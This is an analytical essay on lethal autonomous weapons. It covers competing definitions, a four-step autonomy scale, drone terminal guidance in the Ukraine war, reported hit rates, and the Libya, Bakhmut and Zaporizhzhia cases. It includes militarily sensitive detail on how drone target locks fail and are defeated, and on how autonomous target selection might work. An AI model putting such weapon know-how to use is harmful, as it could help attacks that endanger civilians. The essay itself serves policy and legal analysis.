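# Lethal autonomous weapons and armed robots: what is deployed, and whether they are the nearer danger

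## What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects a target and applies force to it without further human action. Some people who worry about artificial intelligence think these weapons, together with armed drones and robots that are nearly autonomous, are the most immediate AI danger, ahead of frontier chatbots (the leading general-purpose AI models, including when they run as agents that carry out tasks). Others disagree.

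People disagree about autonomous weapons partly because soldiers, manufacturers and diplomats use the word "autonomous" for quite different machines. They often use it to mean "uncrewed", but an uncrewed weapon is simply one with nobody aboard, and either a person or the machine may pick its targets. If a soldier in a bunker drives a ground vehicle and fires its gun using a video feed, the vehicle is uncrewed but not autonomous. A warship with a full crew, on the other hand, may carry a gun that opens fire on incoming missiles by itself.

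Reports of autonomous weapons in Ukraine need particular care. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, held dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers for *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. It found that Ukraine has no legal or policy definition of an autonomous weapon, and that its military uses "autonomous systems" for uncrewed machines in general, or for those with some basic automatic function such as navigation. A drone described this way may hold its course under jamming, the radio interference that cuts a drone off from its operator or from satellite navigation, but it usually does not find, choose and attack a target on its own. Defence contractors add to the confusion by describing a product in whatever terms win the contract, according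 to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis.

### The competing definitions

The most influential definition comes from the US Department of Defense. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, counts a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. The definition includes such weapons even when a supervisor can call off the attack.

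The Pentagon contrasts this with a semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The classification therefore depends on how narrowly the operator defines the target. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a particular model of tank does not, because a weapon sent to attack any tank of that model selects the targets itself.

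A delay between spotting a target and attacking it can blur that line. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search for the tanks one at a time, it is doubtful that a person chose what they hit, and unclear whether the commander who approved the strike on the original formation is accountable for a mistake. The Pentagon has never specified how narrowly an operator must define a target group.

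On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed in early September, but no updated text appears to have been published by early December, which leaves the January 2023 version as the latest public one.

Diplomats have been working on their own definition in the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS). The group meets under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where decisions need every member's consent. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons combined with other technology that together can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator stepping in to perform any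 of those tasks. The wording is provisional and not binding, but it has been fairly stable. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), from Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, treats the drafts from May 2025 to the opening of the group's final session on 31 August 2026 as similar versions of one text.

Three provisos do much to determine which weapons that definition covers. A weapon can still meet the definition even if an operator set the parameters of the target in advance. Without this rule, a government could argue that typing a radar frequency into a weapon amounts to choosing the target. A weapon can also meet it even if an army can use it merely to damage objects, despite the word "lethal" in the name. The third proviso could narrow the definition, because it lets the diplomats exclude certain types of system later.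 A government that wanted a narrower reading could also cite the verb "identify" and argue that a weapon too crude to identify anything falls outside the definition.

Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a formal role as guardian of the law of war, has defined autonomous weapons by what triggers a strike. After a person activates the weapon, it starts a strike by itself when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile", so the user does not know exactly which target it will hit, or when or where. This definition covers much the same weapons as the American and UN definitions, but it emphasises the user's lack of knowledge, which is the reason people object to these weapons. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC still backed the diplomats' definition as workable and urged governments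 not to narrow it.

China has proposed a far narrower definition. Its 2018 position paper for the expert group listed five basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon. Such a weapon is lethal, acts without human control during the entire task, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills regardless of conditions and targets, and learns from its surroundings so that its abilities grow in ways people did not expect.

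If a weapon must meet all five criteria, one with a stop button does not count as autonomous. Neither does one with a target profile, such as a weapon that attacks only radars, because it does not kill regardless of target. No army is known to field a weapon that meets all five, and it is hard to see why a commander would want one that nobody can aim or stop. The law of war already forbids such a weapon because it would be inherently indiscriminate. A ban based on this definition would leave existing arsenals unchanged, which helps explain why definitions have held up the treaty talks for so long.

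People also disagree about where the weapon begins and ends. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande complain that people still look for autonomy in the individual drone, when the decision to strike is moving into the software that commands many drones at once. They want the Pentagon to count that software as an autonomous weapon whenever it can select and engage targets without an operator. A program that proposes or ranks targets for people to approve is a targeting aid, not a weapon. If the same program assigns targets to armed drones without anyone's approval, the program and drones together meet the American definition. The UN draft already seems wide enough to cover that arrangement, since it includes a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components.

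### A four-step scale

A yes-or-no definition groups very different machines together. The scale below separates them by who picks the target and whether a person can still stop the attack. It is a working scale that no government or treaty body has adopted.

| Step | Who picks the target | What a person can do during the attack | Position in "the loop" | Nearest Pentagon category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
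| 1. Remote control | A person | Steer, fire or break off | In | None, or semi-autonomous |
| 2. Machine-finished attack | A person | Sometimes break off; often nothing once software has taken over the steering | In | Semi-autonomous |
| 3. Supervised machine selection | Software, from what its sensors recognise | Watch, and stop the weapon | On | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| 4. Unsupervised machine selection | Software, from what its sensors recognise | Nothing | Out | Autonomous |

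The "loop" in the fourth column is the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to attack it and striking it. A person in the loop has to act before the weapon can attack, a person on the loop can only interrupt the attack, and a person out of the loop can't intervene. Just Security matches "in the loop" roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised ones. These terms are useful but coarse. A pilot who flies a drone all the way into a truck is in the loop, and so is one who marks the truck and then loses contact, but only the first can turn the drone away if a child walks into view.

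American policy does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the Pentagon reissued its directive in 2023, pointed out that the phrase had never appeared in Pentagon policy and that the directive did not ban autonomous weapons. The Pentagon instead asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That standard has no agreed definition, and neither does the main alternative, meaningful human control, a proposed standard for how much a person must know, decide and be able to stop.

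Each step on the scale describes a way of using a weapon, so one machine can move between steps. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets by itself. Just Security reports that Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", which is step 3. But in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive said that an operator must make the final decision on each target, which is step 2. The two uses differ only in a setting and a standing order, and someone examining the wreckage afterwards may be unable to tell which step applied.

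### Six hard cases

An ordinary landmine falls outside this scale, even though nobody chooses its victim and nobody can intervene, as at step 4. It contains no software, and its pressure plate responds to weight without distinguishing a soldier from a farmer or a cow. A mine whose sensors pick out the sound of a tank engine does belong at step 4. Institutions disagree about whether setting off a trigger counts as selection. The Pentagon excludes mines from its directive by name, while the ICRC has called them rudimentary autonomous weapons. In August 2026 the ICRC proposed a ban on autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording very close to the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine.

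With a heat-seeking missile, the pilot chooses an enemy aircraft, waits for the missile's sensor to lock on to the heat of its engine, and fires. The missile does the rest, which makes this a machine-finished attack (step 2). That label becomes debatable when the missile locks on only after launch, because the sensor switches on in mid-flight and homes in on whatever is in its field of view, which may not be the aircraft the pilot chose. The Pentagon still classes such missiles as semi-autonomous, provided that crews use tactics to make it as likely as possible that only the chosen target is in view when the sensor switches on. The classification therefore depends on how well the crew predicts what will be in view. Relying on that prediction is reasonable in an empty sky, but less so when friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby.

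Many warships carry an automatic gun as a last defence against missiles; the American Phalanx is the best known. In automatic mode, its radar detects an incoming object, a computer determines whether it is a threat, and the gun fires, while a sailor watches and can shut it off. That is step 3. But a missile flying just above the waves may leave only seconds between detection and impact. Arguably, a sailor with no time to understand the situation isn't really supervising the gun, which would put it at step 4 in such an attack. Even so, the gun attracts little opposition, because it shoots at objects and protects the crew's lives. The Pentagon requires a senior review for most other autonomous weapons, but exempts supervised ones that defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire at equipment and not at people.

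The Israeli Harpy dates from the early 1990s, so if it counts as autonomous, autonomous weapons predate modern AI. It is a loitering munition, an attack drone that can circle an area until it or its operator finds a target. The Harpy detects enemy radar signals and dives into their source. Its crew chooses the area and the kind of radar but not the particular radar, which makes it step 4 on the working scale. Its defenders can fairly argue that it is lawful, because people make every choice that matters before launch and a switched-on military radar is about as unambiguous a target as war offers. That does not change its category, because a type of target is not a specific target group in the Pentagon's terms, and the UN diplomats have said that presetting the parameters makes no difference. Just Security calls the Harpy only "arguably" autonomous.

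FPV ("first-person view") drones are small, cheap aircraft that a pilot flies through a live video feed. Some now carry a target lock. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and terminal guidance, software that steers a weapon over the last stretch to its target, flies the drone into it even if jamming cuts the link. This is step 2 because a person chose the vehicle, and the Pentagon likewise counts terminal guidance on to a selected target as semi-autonomous. But suppose the lock breaks when the vehicle passes behind trees, and two similar vehicles come out. If the software picks one and continues, it has selected a target without the pilot, and for those few seconds the drone has moved to step 4. More capable recognition software will be able to recover lost targets this way more often, so the pilot's original choice will do less to determine what the drone hits.

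A ground robot with a machine gun looks more like a film's killer robot than any other weapon does, but it may have no autonomy at all. If a soldier steers it, aims its gun and pulls the trigger over a satellite link, it is at step 1, however far away the soldier is. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi north of Kharkiv, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground vehicles and FPV drones and no infantry. Some of the vehicles carried machine guns. CSIS's study of Ukraine found that people still operated these machines by remote control. A given robot may not stay at step 1, however. Ukrainian companies sell target-recognition modules that fit drones and the gun turrets of ground vehicles, and an army that fears losing the link has a strong reason to install one, which need not change the robot's appearance.

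### Three rules of the law of war

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, applies at every level of autonomy. It places duties on states and people, and the UN draft explicitly states that it places none on machines. Most legal arguments about autonomous weapons concern three of its rules. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan and carry out an attack to do everything feasible to spare civilians, including verifying the target and calling off the attack if it proves unlawful.

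Applying any of these rules requires a judgement about a particular place and moment. A person picking a target can make that judgement while looking at it, but when software picks the target, someone has to make most of the judgement earlier, about a type of target and an area, and hope it still holds when the weapon strikes. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to move soldiers. The bus is a lawful target only while the soldiers are aboard, but a weapon relying on that classification would still strike it after it went back to carrying civilians. The ICRC therefore wants governments to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

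## Drones that finish an attack a person began

The most common kind of battlefield autonomy in Ukraine and Russia is the machine-finished attack, step 2 on the working scale. Armies adopted it mainly because of jamming. An FPV pilot needs a radio link to receive video and send commands, and that link is weakest in the last seconds of the flight. As the drone descends, hills, buildings and trees block its signal, and it comes within range of the small jammers that many vehicles carry. The pilot's screen goes blank, and the drone usually crashes or misses. By the summer of 2024, a Ukrainian official was telling Reuters that hit rates for hand-flown drones had fallen, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian FPV team from late 2024 to early 2025, was left "a bit disillusioned" and described the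 drones as highly susceptible to jamming. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, thinks Jajcay was right at the time but that terminal guidance has since largely solved the problem.

Another, much simpler solution is to trail a fibre-optic cable behind the drone, so that there is no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that cable drones now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The pilot keeps control until impact, so these drones stay at step 1. Jamming therefore doesn't push every unit towards autonomy. But the cable limits the drone's range, so cable drones are little use against a truck 100 km behind the front.

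### An attack in order

Software on a drone can do three separate jobs: recognise an object, choose it as a target, and steer towards it. People often confuse these when they see footage of a strike. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist known by the call sign "Flash" who advises the Ukrainian government, urged them to distinguish between the three, according to prm.ua's *Can UAVs automatically capture targets* (2026). When a drone finishes an attack that a person began, the software always steers and sometimes helps recognise the target, but a person chooses it.

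NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test outside Kyiv of the TFL-1, a terminal guidance module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The drone carried the module but no explosive. A pilot flew it by hand towards an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road, then selected the car on a video monitor. A red flash meant that the software had locked on. The pilot let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the car, with its onboard computer constantly correcting the course.

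During those last few hundred metres, the software finds the marked object in each new video frame and steers towards it. In combat, the pilot's link to the drone tends to fail at this stage. If it does, the drone keeps going, but the pilot can no longer see the target or call off the attack.

Longer-range drones work the same way. The Hornet is an American-made fixed-wing attack drone from Swift Beat, a company backed by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Okunev's *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front* describes several days with a Ukrainian crew that uses it against supply vehicles. The drone flies a preset route over the jammers at the front while its operator watches the video for a target. When the operator finds one, they place a cursor over the vehicle and give a "confirm" command, and the drone stays locked on even if the driver speeds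 up or swerves.

Russia's equivalent is the Geran Seeker, a version of the Geran, the Russian copy of Iran's Shahed attack drone. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Flash explains features of Russian Shahed variant* reports an example from Beskrestnov in which the pilot selects a train's locomotive from about a kilometre away. A weak jammer on the locomotive used to offer some protection, but now the drone no longer needs its pilot by the time the jammer can interfere.

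### From trials to mass production

Developers on both sides were working on image lock by mid-2023. Russia's Lancet-3 loitering munition had it later that year, and FPV drones had it by early 2024. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly two million drones it built that year.

Two American think tanks described this situation in the first half of 2025. CSIS wrote in March that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield". In June the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) concluded that neither side had used AI drones at scale, and that both had turned to fibre-optic cable while they waited for the software to mature. It cited a Ukrainian manufacturer who called the technology "raw".

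CSIS's judgement still holds, because by "autonomy" it meant a machine that pursues a goal with little or no supervision in complex surroundings, and a drone that follows a marked truck doesn't do that. The Institute for the Study of War was judging scale, and increased production made its judgement out of date within about a year. One of its researchers, Kateryna Stepanenko, later told Euromaidan Press that Russian drones were increasingly able to pursue a target that an operator had set, though she still saw no automatic decision-making. *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, which includes her comments, drew on more than a dozen interviews with developers, soldiers and analysts.

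Short-range FPV drones came first. A Ukrainian colonel dates the first flights with the TFL-1 to March 2025. Litnarovych's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones* reports that the drone maker Vyriy began mass-producing a model with the module built in that September, and that The Fourth Law's chief executive, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, predicted that most drones at the front would have something similar within six to nine months. By July 2026 Ukrainian factories were fitting the company's modules to tens of thousands of drones a month, DroneXL (2026) reported. One month's output was at least twice the whole order for 2024. Azhnyuk's prediction probably did not come true, since Ukraine makes millions of FPV drones a year and many units have switched to drones controlled by cable. But The Fourth Law is only one supplier, and the head of the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre counts more than 70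 AI and computer-vision systems in use at the front, according to The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026).

Ukraine's "middle-strike" drones followed, with a range of 30 to 200 km according to RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school. Axe writes that they began hitting Russian supply convoys relentlessly in spring 2026. RSIS reports 130 strikes on supply vehicles in May that analysts had assessed. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones hammer Russian supply lines* (2026) reports that by late July Ukrainian units were launching hundreds of middle-strike drones every day, many with AI targeting. The gap between the two numbers suggests that most launches leave no public evidence of a hit, though the numbers cover different months and some drones were aimed at depots and trains. Ukraine's defence ministry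 hopes to buy 100,000 such drones for 2027.

Russia has also added automatic lock to both cheap and expensive drones. In October 2025 Beskrestnov identified it in intercepted video from the Molniya, a simple fixed-wing attack drone. According to Kohanets in *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine-Vision Tracking, Boosting Range and Overcoming Signal Loss*, Russian crews used the lock mainly to hit distant targets when the radio link failed near the ground. The Geran Seeker drew attention in June 2026, and Beskrestnov says that Russia now uses both types extensively. In July the same equipment appeared on the Gerbera, a foam-and-plywood drone that Russia first used as a decoy. A Gerbera costs about $10,000 before the upgrade, while a Geran costs $50,000 to $100,000.

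Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, reports that some Gerans can now also navigate by comparing the ground below with stored map images, which makes jamming satellite signals less effective against them. Unlike terminal guidance, this navigation gets the drone to the right district, where a person or software still has to pick a target.

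### Prices and hit rates

Terminal guidance is cheap. The Fourth Law's modules sold for around $70 in October 2025, according to DroneXL. UAS Vision reported a higher price in *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*, and The Strategist put the cheapest TFL-1 at $150 in August 2026. The Vyriy drone, including the module, cost $448 at its launch.

These prices are hard to reconcile with Azhnyuk's claim that the module adds only 10% to the cost of a drone. If a drone costs $448 with the module included, a $70 module raises its price by about 19%, and a $150 module by about 50%. Guidance still makes economic sense, because a drone that costs 50% more but hits twice as often reduces the cost of each hit by 25%.

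The hit rates are less certain than the prices, and it matters who supplied them.

| What was counted | Without guidance | With guidance | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones that hit their target, 2024 | 30–50% | Not given | A Ukrainian official, to Reuters |
| Drones that hit their target, to early 2025 | 10–20% | 70–80% | CSIS, from its study of Ukrainian forces and makers |
| Effectiveness of strikes, September 2025 | Baseline | 2–4 times higher | The module's maker, The Fourth Law |
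| First ten test launches of the TFL-1 | Not given | 10 out of 10 | Test data reported by *Le Monde* |
| One unit's successful strikes, 2026 | A week's total, before the Hornet | The same total in a day | The unit's deputy commander for drones |

An 80% hit rate is eight times that of hand-flown drones if they hit 10% of the time, but only 1.6 times if they hit half the time. Both figures for hand-flown drones may be accurate, because hit rates depend on the pilot and the amount of jamming. CSIS also counted hits generously, since Ukrainian forces expected a strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than on an exact point.

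The perfect score in the *Le Monde* figures, which RBC-Ukraine relayed, is limited evidence of the drone's accuracy, because a drone that hits three times in four would score ten out of ten in about one of every 18 such trials. The deputy commander, who goes by the call sign Chicago, told Okunev that the Hornet was only part of the reason for success. He said the unit's crews had also gained experience, received better intelligence and learned to make decisions faster.

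Still, the estimates all show a higher hit rate with terminal guidance, and soldiers keep asking for the modules. It seems safe to conclude that the guidance at least doubles the hit rate where jamming is heavy. A more exact figure will need independent tests. Azhnyuk has called for standard benchmarks of how these drones perform in battle.

Guidance also makes pilots easier to replace. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, whereas flying an FPV drone by hand into a moving vehicle takes long practice. An army short of skilled pilots may value the shorter training as much as the resistance to jamming.

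### How the lock fails

Terminal guidance can't help a drone that loses its video link before the pilot has seen and marked the target, as Beskrestnov pointed out. In the summer of 2024 the head of a Ukrainian drone company complained that Russia was placing its jammers along the front line rather than near likely targets, which made it hard to keep contact with drones after launch. AI guidance only shortens the part of the flight in which jamming works, so RSIS goes too far when it describes the guidance as making a drone immune to jamming.

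The lock also depends on how much of the picture the target fills. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that reliability drops quickly when a target is only a few pixels across, and doubling the distance cuts the number of pixels it covers to a quarter. This may explain why the published ranges disagree. CSIS put the average recognition range in combat at 1 km in March 2025, but two months later the manufacturer cited by the Institute for the Study of War complained that FPV cameras couldn't recognise a target at 500 m. Makers presumably quote ranges for their best cameras, while most drones carry cheap ones.

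A drone can miss even after locking on to its target. Footage published in January 2024 showed a Lancet-3 lock on to an armoured vehicle, then swerve at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The manufacturer also reported trouble with moving targets. Later systems seem better with these, and the makers of the new FPV drone that DroneXL describes claim it can lock on to a vehicle travelling at 80 km/h.

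Both armies try to fool drones with inflatable tanks and dummy guns. CSIS says AI can see through decoys and camouflage, but also lists them among the most pressing problems for target recognition. When software finishes an attack that a pilot began, a decoy has to fool the pilot first. If it does, the software will steer the drone into the decoy just as it would into a real target.

Other tricks target the software. Russian crews have painted black and white zebra stripes on supply trucks to confuse the Hornet. One of its operators told Okunev that they should keep painting, which implies that the stripes don't work, but an operator would be unlikely to admit it if they did. Russia has also repainted aircraft and covered them with tyres so that they no longer match the images stored in a drone. Snow can have the same effect. A Ukrainian officer told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests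 AI regularly missed tanks that people could spot. This weakness matters much more when software has to find targets by itself than when a pilot has already marked one.

The most serious failure for people near the target can occur even when the equipment works perfectly. The software tracks an object by its appearance and cannot determine from that whether the object is still a lawful target. Soldiers may abandon a truck and surrender beside it, or a bus full of civilians may pull up alongside. If this happens after jamming has cut the link, nobody can turn the drone away.

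### Is it an autonomous weapon?

Drones that finish an attack a person began are not autonomous weapons under the official definitions, because a person selected the particular target. None of those definitions limits how far the drone can be from the target when it locks on.

The pilot's choice of target is less reliable the farther away the drone is when it takes over. At 100 km/h, a drone would need 18 seconds to reach a target 500 m away, 36 seconds from 1 km, and 72 seconds from 2 km, the longest recognition range that CSIS reported. One Ukrainian guidance kit in the CSIS study can operate by itself from up to 3 km away, a flight of almost two minutes at that speed. More can change around the target during a longer flight. The pilot also knows less when choosing a distant target. A vehicle 2 km away fills a sixteenth of the pixels it would fill at 500 m, so the pilot may be unable to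 tell an army truck from a civilian one.

A defender of these drones could compare them to artillery, since a shell may be in the air for a minute and nobody can call it back. The timing is similar, but a shell lands roughly where the gunner aimed it, while a locked drone follows its target. In 36 seconds a truck doing 80 km/h covers 800 m, which may take it from an empty road into a village. The pilot chose the target but not the place where the drone hits it, and the likely harm to civilians depends heavily on that place. But following the target also makes the drone less likely than a shell to hit an empty road or the house beside it. That advantage probably outweighs the loss of control at a few hundred metres, but this is much less clear at several kilometres with no link.

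Having a pilot choose the target does not protect civilians if the pilot chooses to attack them, and it does not make the attack lawful. Ukrainian military intelligence says that Russian drone units have orders to hit fuel stations and civilian vehicles, including buses, and that the Gerbera Seeker is one of the drones intended for these attacks.

A software update may also be enough to turn a drone that finishes an attack into one that chooses its target. The Fourth Law's staff told NPR that people select the targets, and nobody has claimed otherwise for the TFL-1. But the company's published plans begin with terminal guidance and lead to autonomous search and destroy, according to DroneXL, and units can install its updates in minutes. Soldiers quoted in LB.ua's interview *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* ("It is no longer possible to stop the development", 2026) say that Swift Beat's Bumblebee,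 a small quadcopter, can pick out a particular target and attack it with or without a pilot.

The pilot of a Geran Seeker picks out a locomotive on the screen and lets the drone finish the attack. A small change can let the drone choose the train itself. In UNITED24 Media's *Russia Is Reshaping Air Warfare With AI Drones That Hunt Without GPS*, Beskrestnov describes someone instructing a drone to find railway tracks, follow them until it recognises a train, and attack the locomotive. The damage would look the same, although no person would have chosen that particular train. In June 2026 Beskrestnov said that both sides were running their first combat tests of this kind of target selection. On 6 July a Molniya hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people, and analysis of the wreckage indicated that the drone had chosen the target itself.

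## Drones that choose their own target

The Zaporizhzhia strike is one of the four best-known cases in which an AI-guided drone may have chosen its own target in combat. The others are a battle in Libya in 2020, a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut in about 2024, and recent Ukrainian strikes on Crimea. Unlike the Harpy, the drones in these cases recognise objects in camera images, so they can attack people and vehicles that give off no signal.

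In each case, whether the drone could choose a target is a separate question from whether it did so in the attack concerned. News coverage often treats them as the same question.

### Libya, 2020

In late March 2020 Libya's UN-backed government, with Turkish weapons and advisers, began an offensive against Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander whose forces had been attacking Tripoli for almost a year. The United Nations (2021) Panel of Experts on Libya, which investigates breaches of an arms embargo, later reported that the new weapons turned the war, and that Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by large armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter attack drone made by the Turkish company STM. The panel said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a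 data connection to an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

About two months after publication, news outlets reported that the passage might describe the first time autonomous drones had hunted people. According to Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021), nobody knew whether any soldiers had died, but the panel implied that some probably had.

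The passage doesn't establish that anyone died, or even that a particular autonomous attack took place. It doesn't attribute any strike specifically to a Kargu-2, because of the word "or". It gives no date or place for an attack without an operator, and describes no wreckage from one. The panel cites no specific source for the claim about programming. In a general footnote, it says its account of the fighting draws on confidential military sources, UN reporting, think-tank papers, its own analysis and social media commentary.

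The panel's phrase "significant casualties" refers to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems. *The Verge* took it to mean his troops, in an article that Rešlová reprinted in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a case study in the ICRC's online casebook.

The panel also used its terms loosely. Its table of illegal arms transfers lists the Kargu-2 as a "loitering munition", the same label it gives to a Harpy supplied to the same side. So the panel may not have intended the phrase "lethal autonomous weapons systems" as a considered finding about how crews used the drone.

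Two experts whom *The Verge* interviewed read the passage differently. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies unconventional weapons, thought it "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning to attack. Jack McDonald, of King's College London, kept closer to the text. He accepted that the Kargu-2 could work autonomously but saw no proof that it had. He also pointed out that long-range missiles and howitzers were used in the same fighting, which makes it hard to attribute any death to one weapon.

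STM's statements don't settle the matter. The company had advertised onboard machine learning for use against vehicles and people, but after the panel's report it denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. It had a commercial reason for the advertising and a diplomatic reason for the denial. The UN declined to comment, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

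The Kargu-2's place on the four-step scale therefore depends on facts that nobody has published. It was at step 4 if its crews released it to search for targets, step 2 if a pilot marked each target before the link dropped, and step 1 if a pilot flew it all the way.

Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, argues in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that the search for a first robot killing is misguided, and that it matters more whether the drone could comply with the law of war. Retreating troops include wounded soldiers, whom the law protects once they can no longer fight, and image recognition may not identify someone who is unconscious. Nasu is right that a lawful attack doesn't become unlawful merely because software chose the target. But to judge how near the danger is, we still need to know whether armies have let such drones choose and attack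 human targets.

### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026, *New Scientist* published an article headlined *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's page about the story (2026). The claim came from Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, chief executive of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, who described a single test about two years earlier.

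According to InternetUA, a Ukrainian site summarising *Ars Technica*'s coverage, the quadcopters flew a programmed route to the front line and then switched to an AI mode called "Terminator". In this mode they were to find and attack any target within a set area. Pilots later sent other drones to check the results and saw "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers. Kokhanovskyy's side concluded that the quadcopters had killed them.

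On this account, people saw only bodies, and they needed other drones to find them. This suggests the quadcopters sent back no useful video, in which case nobody watched the attacks. Soldiers near Bakhmut in 2024 could also have died from shelling, a mine or a piloted drone, perhaps before the test began. Footage of the same ground taken just before the quadcopters arrived would rule out some of these explanations, and fragments beside the bodies could rule out others.

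Kokhanovskyy runs a drone company and could benefit from a reputation for advanced technology, but he was describing an attack that might bring legal trouble, and he presented it as a one-off rather than a product for sale. A Ukrainian commander said that his drone pilots use only semi-autonomous systems and that people always make the key decisions, which is compatible with an isolated experiment by someone else. It seems more likely than not that the test took place. The deaths are plausible, but one interested person's account of what others saw afterwards is not enough to confirm them.

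The story sounded more certain as it spread. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) said that a manufacturer had "confirmed" the killings and changed "a couple" of bodies to two soldiers, though it added "if true". It put the number of quadcopters at ten. If that is right, most of them missed, hit something other than a person, or killed people the observers did not find. The test is therefore very weak evidence of how well the software could pick targets.

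If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, this was step 4, and people chose almost nothing except the area. Such an attack could easily hit friendly troops or civilians. Nasu's analysis of the Kargu-2 offers the best defence of the practice, which is that a commander can largely avoid confusing soldiers with civilians by confining the drones to areas without civilians. Parts of the front near Bakhmut may have met that condition. But an order to attack everything in the area would still include soldiers who were wounded or trying to surrender, and Nasu thinks that knowingly using a system that cannot spare them may amount to an illegal order to take no prisoners.

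### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is much better. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone heading for a petrol station in the city failed to get round a nearby building, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

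The main investigation, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), appeared in the *New York Times* seven weeks later. It drew on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined wreckage from this strike and others in the city. They concluded that people had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station. They believed that once it was close, the drone chose its exact target itself, "most likely propane tanks".

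Their case rests on several findings of unequal strength, listed in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and the one that killed was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Radio silence shows only that a drone isn't sending, but a drone without an antenna can't receive commands either. A drone on a fibre-optic cable would also be silent and have no antenna, but investigators would probably have noticed its spool of cable. So it is very likely that nobody was steering.

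But a drone without a pilot may just be flying to stored coordinates, so the onboard equipment matters. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs and said it doesn't sell the computer in Russia, but that resellers stock it widely. Kateryna Bondar, the CSIS researcher, called the module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI.

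The module alone doesn't prove that a drone chooses its own target. That depends on the software, and the same computer could instead run the kind of image-based navigation that some Gerans use. The Insider notes that in August Ukrainian intelligence reported finding one of these computers in a new Russian cruise missile.

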